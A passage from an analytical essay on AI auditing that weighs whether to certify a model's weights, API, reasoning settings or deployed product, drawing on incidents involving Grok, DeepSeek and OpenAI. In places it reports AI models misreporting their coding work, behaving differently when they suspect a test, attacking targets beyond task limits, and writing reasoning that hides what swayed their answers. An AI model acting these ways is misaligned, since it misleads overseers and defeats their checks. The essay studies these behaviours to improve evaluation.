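A broader study from May 2026 ran 79 models from 24 providers through OpenRouter and also found that safety behaviour under one model name varied with the host, so the problem isn't limited to Gemini. Outright substitution seems rare, though. When Parikh checked 96 endpoints for 13 open models in October 2026, the answers from 92 matched the advertised model. Of the other four, one served Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one matched the advertised model with reasoning turned off, and two remained unexplained.

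Smaller differences are common. In the same audit, 22 of the 96 endpoints gave detectably different answers from other hosts of the same model, and Parikh cites an earlier test in which 11 of 31 Llama endpoints differed from Meta's own weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) measures how well short answers identify a model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.971 when the hosts were the same and 0.880 when the reference answers came from a different host. So a model stays mostly recognisable when it changes hosts, but perhaps a quarter to a third of endpoints alter it measurably.

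None of these figures measures values. Parikh's questions ask for the name of a sound or a poet, for example, and two endpoints could agree on all of them while refusing harmful requests at different rates. A test with political material gives more reason for caution. Researchers used OpenRouter to have eight open models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence. The share of sentences that got the same label every time ranged from 26% to 92% across the models. If Model M's audit relied on a grader reached through OpenRouter, some of the model's apparent lean could come from the grader's host.

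Hosting has already undermined at least one published result. In 2025, Arun Jose wrote a paper on models whose written reasoning becomes illegible. After another researcher showed that legibility varied drastically between hosts of nominally the same model, Jose conceded in 2026 that bad hosting set-ups had contaminated the findings.

### Whether an auditor should certify it

The best argument for certifying the API is that businesses build on it. A bank's assistant and a newspaper's chatbot may have nothing in common except the endpoint they call, so a result about the endpoint is useful to both. Testing through the API also excludes the choices a developer makes for its own app. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) used named versions of each model on Microsoft's cloud, with the content filter at its lowest setting, so that it would measure the conduct of the models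 and not of a "product layer". It adds that commercial assistants built on the same models may behave differently.

That isolation is only partial on a closed API. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) tested 11 open models with no system prompt, so that any refusal would reflect what the model had learned. An auditor who runs open weights on their own machine can confirm that nothing else was added. On someone else's API, the provider may add text even when the auditor leaves the system prompt blank, as the 1,247 tokens for Grok 4.7 suggest.

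The other objection is that most people never use the API. They use apps, and *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* found that chat interfaces gave less accurate answers than the API even with web search off. Developers who do call the API rarely leave the system prompt empty. Stripping down the call to isolate the model therefore makes the test less like the products businesses ship. An auditor can reduce this problem by repeating the questions under a few typical system prompts, but the certificate will be longer and less tidy.

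On balance, the API is a reasonable thing to certify, provided the certificate identifies the tested system as an endpoint, not as the weights. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how easily people can get around a system's safety controls, takes this approach by treating whatever answers the prompt as the system under test, whether that is a bare model or a model surrounded by guards.

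Model M's certificate would also need to name the host, the snapshot if there is one, and any settings left at their defaults. It should report blocked requests separately. If a filter stopped 300 of the 1,200 questions, the finding about Model M's own answers is based on the other 900. A business that calls the same endpoint in the same way can use the result until that configuration changes. A business that buys Model M through a reseller would do better to rerun the questions there, since a new test costs little and the original may have covered a different system.

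## Whether a model with reasoning switched on is a different model

Of the settings a tester can leave blank in an API call, the one for reasoning may matter most. If $r$ stands for the reasoning a model writes out first, often called its chain of thought, the chance of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ becomes

$$p(y \mid x, s; \theta) = \sum_r p(r \mid x, s; \theta)\; p(y \mid x, r, s; \theta)$$

The weights $\theta$ produce both the reasoning $r$ and the reply. Changing the setting $s$ changes which reasoning the model is likely to write, and therefore the reply, but not $\theta$. With reasoning off, $r$ is empty.

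An auditor who certifies weights can say that the model is the same with reasoning on or off, but one who certifies behaviour has a new set-up to test. Some products switch to different weights when reasoning is turned on, which makes it a different model by either definition.

### A switch, a dial and a router

The simplest arrangement is one set of weights with a switch for reasoning. Free ChatGPT users have had one since August 2026, when OpenAI added a "Think" button that gives the default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, more time on a hard question. Shared weights make Model M more likely to answer questions about parties similarly in both modes, but a certificate for one mode doesn't cover the other until someone has asked both the same questions.

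API callers can turn reasoning on or off by accident. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for developers, GPT-5.1 does no reasoning by default, whereas earlier models default to medium effort and don't allow reasoning to be turned off. A tester who never set the reasoning effort parameter and moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have turned reasoning off by changing the model's name.

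Many newer models can't run with reasoning switched off. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject any request with the effort set to "none". Claude Fable 5 also always reasons, according to launch guidance quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The hosting company Tinfoil notes that the open models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 always reason too, and default to maximum effort. For all these models, the raw API and the reasoning-enabled endpoint are the same. At least one reseller accepts "none" for Claude Fable 5 but runs it at the default effort, so a tester could mistake the result for a run without reasoning.

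GPT-5.6 has six reasoning effort levels, from "none" to "max", and a separate choice between standard and "pro" modes, which makes twelve combinations. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, puts the level beside the model's name in its results, as in "Claude Fable 5.2 (max)". Certificates should do the same, although the level doesn't set an exact amount of reasoning. OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every level, so two questions at "high" can get very different amounts of reasoning. The API reports the number of reasoning tokens for each reply, so an auditor can publish those counts.

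A certificate for "medium" is probably some evidence about "high", but how much is an empirical question. Testing the lowest and highest settings is a sensible start. If the results agree, it would be a little surprising if the settings in between differed, though they could. Cost is the main obstacle. OpenAI says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. Model M's 1,200 questions would take 360,000 reasoning tokens at 300 per question, and 36 million at 30,000 per question.

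Capping the length of replies to save money can also bias the sample. The cap includes the reasoning, so a model can run out of tokens before it writes any visible answer. If Model M's reasoning is longest for the most controversial party, the missing answers will mostly be about that party.

In conversations, another setting controls whether the model can use its reasoning from earlier turns. GPT-5.6 models do so by default, while OpenAI's earlier models by default see only the earlier messages and replies. Suppose Model M infers in its reasoning that a user supports a certain party. Under the newer default, that guess can affect an answer three questions later. An audit that asks each question in a new conversation can't detect this, because there is no earlier reasoning to use.

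A router chooses between separate models. ChatGPT had one when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, gpt-5-main, which answered most questions, and a slower one, gpt-5-thinking, for harder problems. The router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Users who reached their usage limits got smaller versions of both models.

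A certificate for gpt-5-thinking would not have covered gpt-5-main, because the weights were different. Certifying both models wouldn't have covered the product either. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models, so the share of answers from each model could change while both sets of weights stayed fixed. For the API, the card lists only gpt-5-thinking and its smaller versions. An auditor who tested only those would have missed the model that produced most of ChatGPT's answers.

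OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that one model would now give Plus and Pro subscribers both instant and more considered answers, with a slider for effort. The company didn't want higher effort to feel like "switching to a different model". That goal concerns tone and style, and two answers can sound alike but differ in substance. The name still doesn't reliably identify the weights, because OpenAI's coding tool Codex kept the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol when the chat app moved to the August one.

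### Measured differences

The GPT-5 card gives a rare side-by-side comparison of a fast model and a reasoning model sold as one product. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse. The unsafe shares below are 100% minus OpenAI's safety scores.

| Test (lower is better) | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Unsafe replies to jailbreaks: non-violent crime | 6.6% | 0.5% |
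| Unsafe replies to jailbreaks: violence | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Unsafe replies to jailbreaks: abuse, disinformation, hate | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Unsafe replies to jailbreaks: sexual content | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Wrong answers to short factual questions, without web search | 47% | 40% |

The reasoning model did better on every line, and on jailbreaks by a wide margin. For the product as a whole, the result depended on the router. If the router had sent a tenth of the requests about non-violent crime to gpt-5-thinking, about 6.0% of the replies would have been unsafe, compared with about 3.6% if it had sent half. These figures assume that the routing was unrelated to how dangerous each request was, which seems unlikely for a router that looked at their content.

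I'm wary of reading the table as showing the effect of reasoning, though. The two models had different weights and training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the extra thinking from that of the training.

A result not visible in the last line points slightly the other way. On those factual questions, gpt-5-main was right 46% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 55%. Of the questions it failed to get right, gpt-5-main answered about 87% wrongly and left the rest unanswered. For gpt-5-thinking the figure was about 89%, so the reasoning model was no more likely to leave a question unanswered when it didn't get it right. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini also reasoned, but it answered only a third of such questions wrongly, so on this measure of honesty the choice of model mattered far more than whether it reasoned.

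Independent work has found a clearer drawback. Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench*, which tests whether models decline questions that have no good answer, and found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at this on average. This study, too, compares models with different training, so it can't isolate the effect of switching reasoning on. Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 can't either, because more than the reasoning setting changed.

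The clearest figures comparing one set of weights at two effort levels measure how often a model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning expressed such awareness in 41.1% of samples at "xhigh" effort and 50.6% at "max". Part of the rise may be because longer reasoning has more room for such remarks. But if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an audit at high effort could make it look better behaved than it is in real use. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

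Reasoning effort can also change how two models compare. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and the improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings.

The choice of setting therefore matters, and one company can choose differently from one month to the next. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update, all safety tests used the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because those account for "the vast majority of usage". Capability tests used maximum effort, to find the upper bound. Four weeks later, the headline comparisons of honesty and rule-following in the Astra card used maximum effort. At that setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work four times as often as Astra and was ten times as likely to omit that its search tool was unavailable.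 Both choices are defensible, but we can't infer from the Astra ratios how the two models compare at low effort.

Reporting results by reasoning setting is not hard. OpenAI reported disallowed-content results for the instant and thinking versions of GPT-5.2 in separate columns, and for the July release of GPT-5.6 it replaced single performance scores with curves across effort levels. A values audit could publish the same kind of curve.

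None of these figures measures political balance, so Model M's auditor would need a new comparison. Suppose 5% of answers favour a party at low effort and 3% at maximum. With 1,200 independent questions at each level, a standard significance test would detect the gap about seven times in ten. That's decent for a first look, but if the test found no significant difference, the auditor couldn't rule out a gap of this size.

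### Raw reasoning, a summary or nothing

Turning reasoning on gives an auditor more to examine, if the developer allows it. OpenAI's API doesn't return the reasoning text. Callers learn how many tokens it used, and may receive it in encrypted form to pass back in a later call, but they can't read it. An auditor with only this access can certify the answers at a given effort level but can say little about how the model reached them. Token counts might offer a weak clue. If Model M uses three times as many reasoning tokens on questions about one party as on otherwise identical questions about the others, the difference is worth investigating.

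Some services provide a summary of the model's reasoning, which may come from a second model. If the summary mentions an intention to help one party, the auditor has good reason to investigate. A summary that shows no problem is much weaker evidence, since the summariser may have left out the one sentence that mattered. If a second model wrote the summary, the auditor is also relying on that model.

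Raw reasoning is the full text as the model wrote it. Anyone who runs an open reasoning model can read it, but for closed models the developer has to grant access, as OpenAI did for part of Apollo's test. It helps auditors distinguish cases that look identical from the model's actions. In simulated hacking contests run by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the limits of its task. Its actions alone didn't show whether it had noticed those limits. In a subset of runs chosen because such behaviour was more likely, the model considered the limits in its reasoning every time.

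An auditor can also use raw reasoning to check the audit itself. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. An AI monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 73 tasks with Sol and 34 with Astra, a drop of 53%. Astra might have done better only because it noticed more often that it was being tested, since its reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed signs of this awareness, the drop was about 57%. Tests that Astra recognised in its written reasoning therefore don't explain the improvement, though suspicions it never wrote down still might.

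Access to reasoning affects what "honest" means in a test. The GPT-5 card defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. An auditor who can't see the reasoning can check only whether the reply misrepresents the actions. With reasoning switched off, the model has no written reasoning to misrepresent, so it could score better on this measure without being more truthful to users.

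### How well the reasoning explains the answer

All this would be more useful if the reasoning reliably reflected what produced the reply, a property researchers call faithfulness. In the formula at the start of this section, the reply depends on the prompt $x$ directly as well as on the reasoning $r$, so something in the prompt can sway the reply without appearing in the reasoning.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In most cases, someone reading the reasoning would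 not have learned that the hint had affected the answer.

I think reasoning can still be useful in an audit even if it often leaves out what influenced an answer, because an auditor doesn't need it to mention the influence every time. Suppose a party's name sways ten of Model M's answers, and the reasoning mentions this a quarter of the time, independently in each case. The chance of at least one mention is then $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 94%. The real chance could be lower, since a model that leaves out an influence once may leave it out every time. Still, the example helps explain how reasoning can be a poor account of individual answers and a good source of leads. In 2025, OpenAI also found, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments, that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone.

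The 2026 results are less encouraging. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely than that of earlier models to contain incriminating information when the model misbehaves. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without written reasoning. OpenAI tested it that way internally but has no current plans to offer the setting. As models become able to work out more without writing it down, auditors can infer less from written reasoning that shows no misbehavior. Anthropic ranks Claude Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning, which raises a related concern.

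If Model M's reasoning includes a plan to make one party look good, that is strong evidence against the certificate, even if the final answer seems balanced. Finding no such plan in 1,200 chains of thought is some evidence in the certificate's favor, but weaker than it would have been in 2025, and the certificate should still rest mainly on the answers.

### Which setting to certify

Supporters of certifying the reasoning-enabled endpoint can point out that it is the most capable form of the model. Bad values do more damage in a system that can plan a long task than in one that answers at once, so it makes sense for auditors to examine that form most closely. Raw reasoning, where auditors can get it, also gives them more evidence than answers alone. Models that always reason have no other endpoint to certify.

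The argument from capability supports testing a model at high effort, but those tests can't replace tests at other settings. More thinking can make a model more careful in one respect and less in another. In the GPT-5 tests, the fast model gave over ten times as many unsafe replies to jailbreaks about non-violent crime as gpt-5-thinking did, so a certificate based on gpt-5-thinking alone would have made the product look safer than it was.

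OpenAI didn't rerun its safety tests on GPT-5's "pro" setting, which spent extra computing power on parallel work. It treated the results for gpt-5-thinking as "strong proxies" instead. The weights were the same, so this was a reasonable guess, but it could have been wrong. Suppose a system writes eight independent answers and picks one, and that 1% of answers favour a political party. At least one of the eight will be partisan 7.7% of the time. A selection rule that picked a partisan answer whenever there was one would therefore raise the rate from 1% to 7.7%, while one that avoided them could bring it close to zero.

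The other objection concerns which reasoning settings people use. ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, and most of its use is at the lowest settings. If the certificate is for voters who type a quick question into an app, the fast answer is what matters, and a finding at maximum effort applies mostly to other users.

I would lead with the result at the setting most users get and report maximum effort separately. Where the two results differ, the certificate should give both, since an average describes neither. For Model M, auditors might run all 1,200 questions at "low" and a random 200 at "max", and publish the reasoning token counts with the results. The smaller sample would miss modest differences, but it should catch a large one at a sixth of the cost of running the full set at "max".

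## The product as the thing certified

Most voters who ask Model M about parties will do so through a product. A product is the client (an app, a website or an account on a social network) together with its system prompt, memory, tools, harness and safeguards. The model's weights run inside the product. A company can keep offering the same product while the system it serves changes.

To certify the product, an auditor has to use it as a customer would. For Model M, that means opening accounts, typing the 1,200 questions into the app and recording the answers shown on screen. Web search stays on if the company turns it on by default. Some test accounts need a history of past chats, because memory can bring a user's earlier remarks about politics into a new answer. A result for a new account may not hold for one with two years of memory. This testing is also slower than calling an API.

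### The argument that safety is not a property of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main argument for looking beyond the model in March 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an AI's output does harm often depends on how somebody uses it.
2. The model usually can't see that use, and a person with bad intentions can hide it.
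3. A model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones has to grant both or refuse both.
4. So tests of the model alone can't settle whether it is safe, and most defences against misuse have to sit outside it.

Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may tell the reader to click a link before a deadline, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. Suppose one in 100 requests for such an email comes from a fraudster, and all the requests read alike. A model that refuses them all turns away 99 honest people for each fraudster. An email scanner can do better because it can check the link.

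Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse. They think the argument also applies to bias and accidents in many cases, "though less strongly". They exempt content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also accept that it makes sense to study models when the worry is that people will rely on wrong answers, and cite an investigation in which most models often answered election questions incorrectly.

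That last concession covers much of what a values audit examines. If Model M misstates a party's tax policy, the statement is false whoever reads it, so the first premise doesn't apply. Fairness, however, sometimes depends on the product. A one-sided speech is fine from a speechwriting tool but not from a voting guide, and the model can't identify which product it is running in unless its input includes that information.

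The case for certifying a product's values therefore also requires that the parts around the model change what it tends to do. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can alter an AI's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

Cullen O'Keefe replied to the essay in May 2024. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, he argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help.

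The strongest reply is practical. Products number in the thousands and can change every week, whereas a flaw in a model can reach everything built on it. In China alone, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed a mandatory registration by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. Testing each of them monthly would take about 11,000 audits a year, but if they all ran on 20 models, testing the models monthly would take 240. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes how the political constraints bundled with the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1-0528 could spread as developers around the world adopt the model, and shape how millions of people understand China.

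The reply works for faults that start in the weights, so a bad result for a model is a warning to every company that builds on it. But a good result doesn't show that their products are free of faults, because a product can add its own.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. One way to use it is through an account on the social network X, which replies when users mention it. On 8 July 2025 the account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's apology, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces, blamed an update to code "upstream of the @grok bot". It called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". The update had been active for 16 hours.

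The faulty code had added a set of old instructions to the prompt. To find the ones responsible, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see whether the result changes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) lists the three that xAI identified. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which in a thread of extremist posts meant writing another one. The third told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

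The experiment was the right kind for separating the prompt's effect from the model's, but without a rate for each line, outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed. xAI claimed that the fault was independent of the model, but the model's weights still generated the posts, and a different model might have ignored the same instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, judged that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a part. A company also has a commercial reason to attribute a scandal to code it can delete.

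If xAI's account is right, an audit of the weights or the raw API would have missed the fault, because neither contained the old instructions. The kind of system prompt review that *AISPA* describes might have flagged the line about giving offence. It would probably have approved the other two lines, because they resemble ordinary company guidance on writing for social media. If the reviewer had worked from a published prompt, it might not have included text that the code added later.

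To catch the problem, an auditor would have had to test the account on X, in threads that contained extremist posts, at the right time. A quick check at a random moment each week has a 16 in 168 chance, or just under 10%, of falling within a 16-hour window. A quick check at the same time every day has a two in three chance.

An audit of the weights could still have given a different warning. The auditor could have told Grok to match the tone of an extremist post and counted how often it did. That would have measured how susceptible the model was to such an instruction, but not whether any product was giving it one.

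### One name, different limits

Grok's behaviour depended on where people used it. In late December 2025, X users were asking the Grok account to undress people in photographs. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that around half of 20,000 sampled images made between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%.

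Most of the announced limits applied to X. On 9 January, Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that Grok was asking users on X to pay before they could generate or edit images, while the standalone app still let people generate them for free. Five days later, X announced blocks on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The wording quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) covers "the Grok account" and "Grok in X". Matthews (2026) points out that the announcement didn't mention the standalone site. A researcher at AI Forensics could still produce photorealistic nudity there.

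Nine reporters then tested the chatbot itself, as Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes. dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people* gives details of the first round, held between 14 and 16 January. The reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and asked for sexualised versions, and Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests (82%). In a separate test, The Verge got Grok to undress a male reporter in the app, on the website and in the chatbot interface on X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. So even "Grok on X" covers both a public account and a private chat, which may have different limits.

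The 82% and the figure of under 10% measure different things. Reuters counted how often Grok complied with requests its reporters designed. AI Forensics counted the share of images posted by the account that showed people in few clothes, which depends on what users ask for as well as on what Grok refuses. The paywall had changed who was asking by then, so new safeguards may explain only part of the fall. AI Forensics also found full nudity and sexual acts on Grok.com and in the app, far more explicit than the images on X, which is better evidence that the paths differed.

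An audit of the X account in mid-January would have recorded a large improvement and missed what the app was doing. An audit of the weights could have established that the model could and would make such images, but not which services allowed it, so each client needed its own test. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) identifies three variants of Grok and finds that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. The split between clients also affected outside scrutiny, because the British regulator Ofcom (2026) could investigate X but not the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok.

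The case also tests the second premise of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In a note to their essay, they call intimate images made without consent an excellent example of that premise, because the model has no information about whether the person agreed. But the Reuters reporters warned Grok that the subjects had not consented or would be humiliated, and it often produced the images anyway. Missing context can't explain those images. The failure was in the weights or the safeguards, which should have acted on the warning.

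### DeepSeek in the app and out of it

With Grok, the evidence points mostly to the layers around the model. It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek's answers about Chinese politics come from the model or from the layers around it. The company released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and it also runs the model in its own app. That month Fortune (2025) found that a small version running on a laptop would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, the suppression of the Uyghurs and China's president, Xi Jinping. The online version would not answer when asked for information about Xi.

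Fortune was running a distilled version of R1, since the full model doesn't fit on a laptop. This was a smaller Qwen or Llama model that DeepSeek had altered to incorporate information from R1. The comparison therefore changed the weights as well as the product, so it doesn't show that the app was censoring an uncensored model.

Interconnected's *Was Zuck Right about Chinese AI Models* reports a more useful comparison. It asked DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen a question about 1989 and one about Xi Jinping, both in the companies' own chat services and on Nebius, a cloud company with data centres in Finland and France.

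| Model and path | Question about 1989 | Question about Xi Jinping |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, official chat | Declined | Declined |
| DeepSeek, on Nebius | Declined | Answered in Chinese, in the style of a state news agency |
| Qwen, official chat | Answered | Error message |
| Qwen, on Nebius | Answered | Answered |

This comparison covers only two questions. Qwen answered both on Nebius, so Nebius was probably not filtering these subjects, and DeepSeek's refusal to discuss 1989 there likely came from the weights. Both models answered the question about Xi more openly outside the official chat, which suggests that the official services added their own restrictions.

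Larger studies support the view that some of the censorship is in R1's weights. *R1dacted* (2025) assembled about 10,030 English prompts that reliably trigger it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which the behaviour persisted across languages and in models distilled from R1, and concludes that training or design choices are involved, not just the API. Fortune's laptop test suggests that distilled models inherit the refusals unevenly. The weights may affect more than refusals. The American standards agency NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American reference models.

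*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) provides a cleaner test of the outer layer, although the paper wasn't about politics. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.6 questions about company reports through Moonshot's own API, the API refused 20 of them as "high risk". They sent the identical requests through a third-party proxy to the same Moonshot backend, and all 20 were answered. One report that triggered the filter came from the American clothing company Ralph Lauren and mentioned that protests in Hong Kong had disrupted its business. Only the route had changed, so these refusals aren't evidence about Kimi's weights.

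Filters like this can also be inconsistent. Lantern, which makes tools for getting round internet censorship, summarises a 2026 study that sent the same queries to Chinese chat services five times. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked exactly the same inputs each time. At the output stage, the services blocked 349 queries, but only 29 of them in all five rounds. An auditor who asked each question once could easily get an answer that the next user would not.

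Whether an auditor should test the weights or the app depends on who needs the result. A European newspaper that wants to run R1 on its own servers needs a test of the weights, because it cannot assume that running the model outside the official app removes the censorship. Someone choosing an app needs a test of the app, which might block questions that the weights alone would answer. To find out which layer causes a refusal, an auditor has to put the same questions to both the weights and the app. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* used this design on an earlier generation of Chinese models, comparing versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face with the versions approved by China's internet regulator.

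### Faults that need two components

Neumann and Singh argue that some faults arise only when components act on one another, in a process they call a cascade. Testing the model and the product separately can still miss these faults. They give the example of a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's classifier reads all this as a crisis, so the chatbot's model writes a crisis response and the system files a formal report. The employee had made only a passing remark, and each component may have done what its makers intended.

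A test of the model on its own would not include the database or the classifier. A black-box test of the chatbot might reveal the report, but the auditor couldn't tell which component to fix. This test might also miss the problem if the test account had no late-night messages to retrieve. And because the components are split between companies, there may be nobody who can trace the remark through all of them.

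Their example is hypothetical, but Grok 4 had a real fault of this kind in July 2025. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found a viral meme about "MechaHitler", and gave that as its name. The bad answer required both the model and the search tool, as well as the previous week's scandal. Without search, the model had no such answer to give, and the search tool had correctly found what people were saying online.

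A related fault appeared when users asked Grok what it thought. It reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree with them. xAI changed the system prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025), the new prompt also included the words "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so xAI evidently didn't regard this as only a prompt problem. The tendency to look for Musk's opinions seems to have come from the weights, though search let Grok find them.

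Filters can interact with search as well. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), researchers gave models long prompts made up of encyclopedia summaries. Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, rejected every prompt that contained 1,024 summaries. Moonshot rejected prompts to Kimi K3 that contained 512 or 1,024, though one game in eight at the larger size went through. Smaller prompts passed in both cases. If each document has a chance $p$ of containing something that triggers the filter, the chance that it blocks a prompt with $N$ documents is

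$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p$ at 0.5%, a filter would block about 5% of prompts with ten documents and 92% of those with 512. Suppose Model M's app adds ten web pages to each question about a party. When the auditor tests each part separately, the filter might pass all 1,200 questions and the search tool might return sensible pages. But with the pages added, the filter would block about 60 of the questions. If pages about one party contain more of the trigger words, the app will refuse to discuss that party more often than the others, even though nobody instructed it to.

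Neumann and Singh don't measure how common such faults are, and testing for them could take many tests. A product with eight components that can each be on or off has 256 possible set-ups. Auditors who start with everything off and then turn on one component at a time need only nine, but they never test two components together. Pairwise testing, a method from software testing, needs only six well-chosen set-ups to cover every pair of the eight components in all four on-off combinations. This should reveal a fault that depends on two components, provided that the fault shows up reliably and the test questions can trigger it. It can miss a fault that depends on three, and it can't reveal one that depends on web content that doesn't exist yet, such as the MechaHitler meme before July 2025.

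Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran in 2025, paired organisations that had deployed generative AI with specialist testing firms to try out testing whole applications. Its lessons fit the argument about cascades fairly well. The risks worth testing depended on what each application was for, and testers could not expect to find suitable test data ready-made. Another lesson was to examine the steps inside an application, since testing only the final output may not be enough. That requires cooperation from whoever runs the application, which an outsider with an ordinary account doesn't have.

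### What a product certificate can promise

The product is the right thing to certify when the claim is about what its users will see. The certificate should name the client, the country, the type of account, and whether memory and search were on. In January 2026, the name "Grok" was too broad to identify the client. The certificate should also describe the test conversations, because questions typed into an empty chat would not have revealed how Grok behaved in a thread of extremist posts.

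For Model M, an auditor could put all 1,200 questions to the app and repeat a random 200 through the raw API. Suppose the app favours a party in 6% of its answers and the API in 1%. The likely cause is something the app adds, and the company can look for it by removing one component at a time, as xAI did. If both rates are 6%, the fault is more likely in the weights or a layer that the two paths share. Businesses that have built products on Model M should then hear about it too.

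## What laws and official codes name as the model

The developer has to fix Model M's lean if an auditor traces it to the weights, but the customer has to fix it if it comes from a prompt the customer wrote. Lawmakers divide responsibility similarly, so they have to define what each company is responsible for. The most detailed attempt is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. It sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models and those that provide or use AI systems.

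### Where a model ends and a system begins

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and can become part of many other products. Under recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface.

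The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list the ways a company can put a model on the EU market, including a download, an API, a web chatbot and a mobile app. Under EU law, all four readings of Model M's certificate therefore refer to the same model. The app is also a system, and a developer that offers both the model and the system has both sets of duties. When another company builds a product on Model M's API, the developer remains responsible for the model and the other company becomes responsible for the system.

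The guidelines identify general-purpose models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations. Above $10^{25}$, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most advanced models, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk. The Commission disregards safeguards when it classifies a model this way, so for this one purpose, Model M is the model without its filters.

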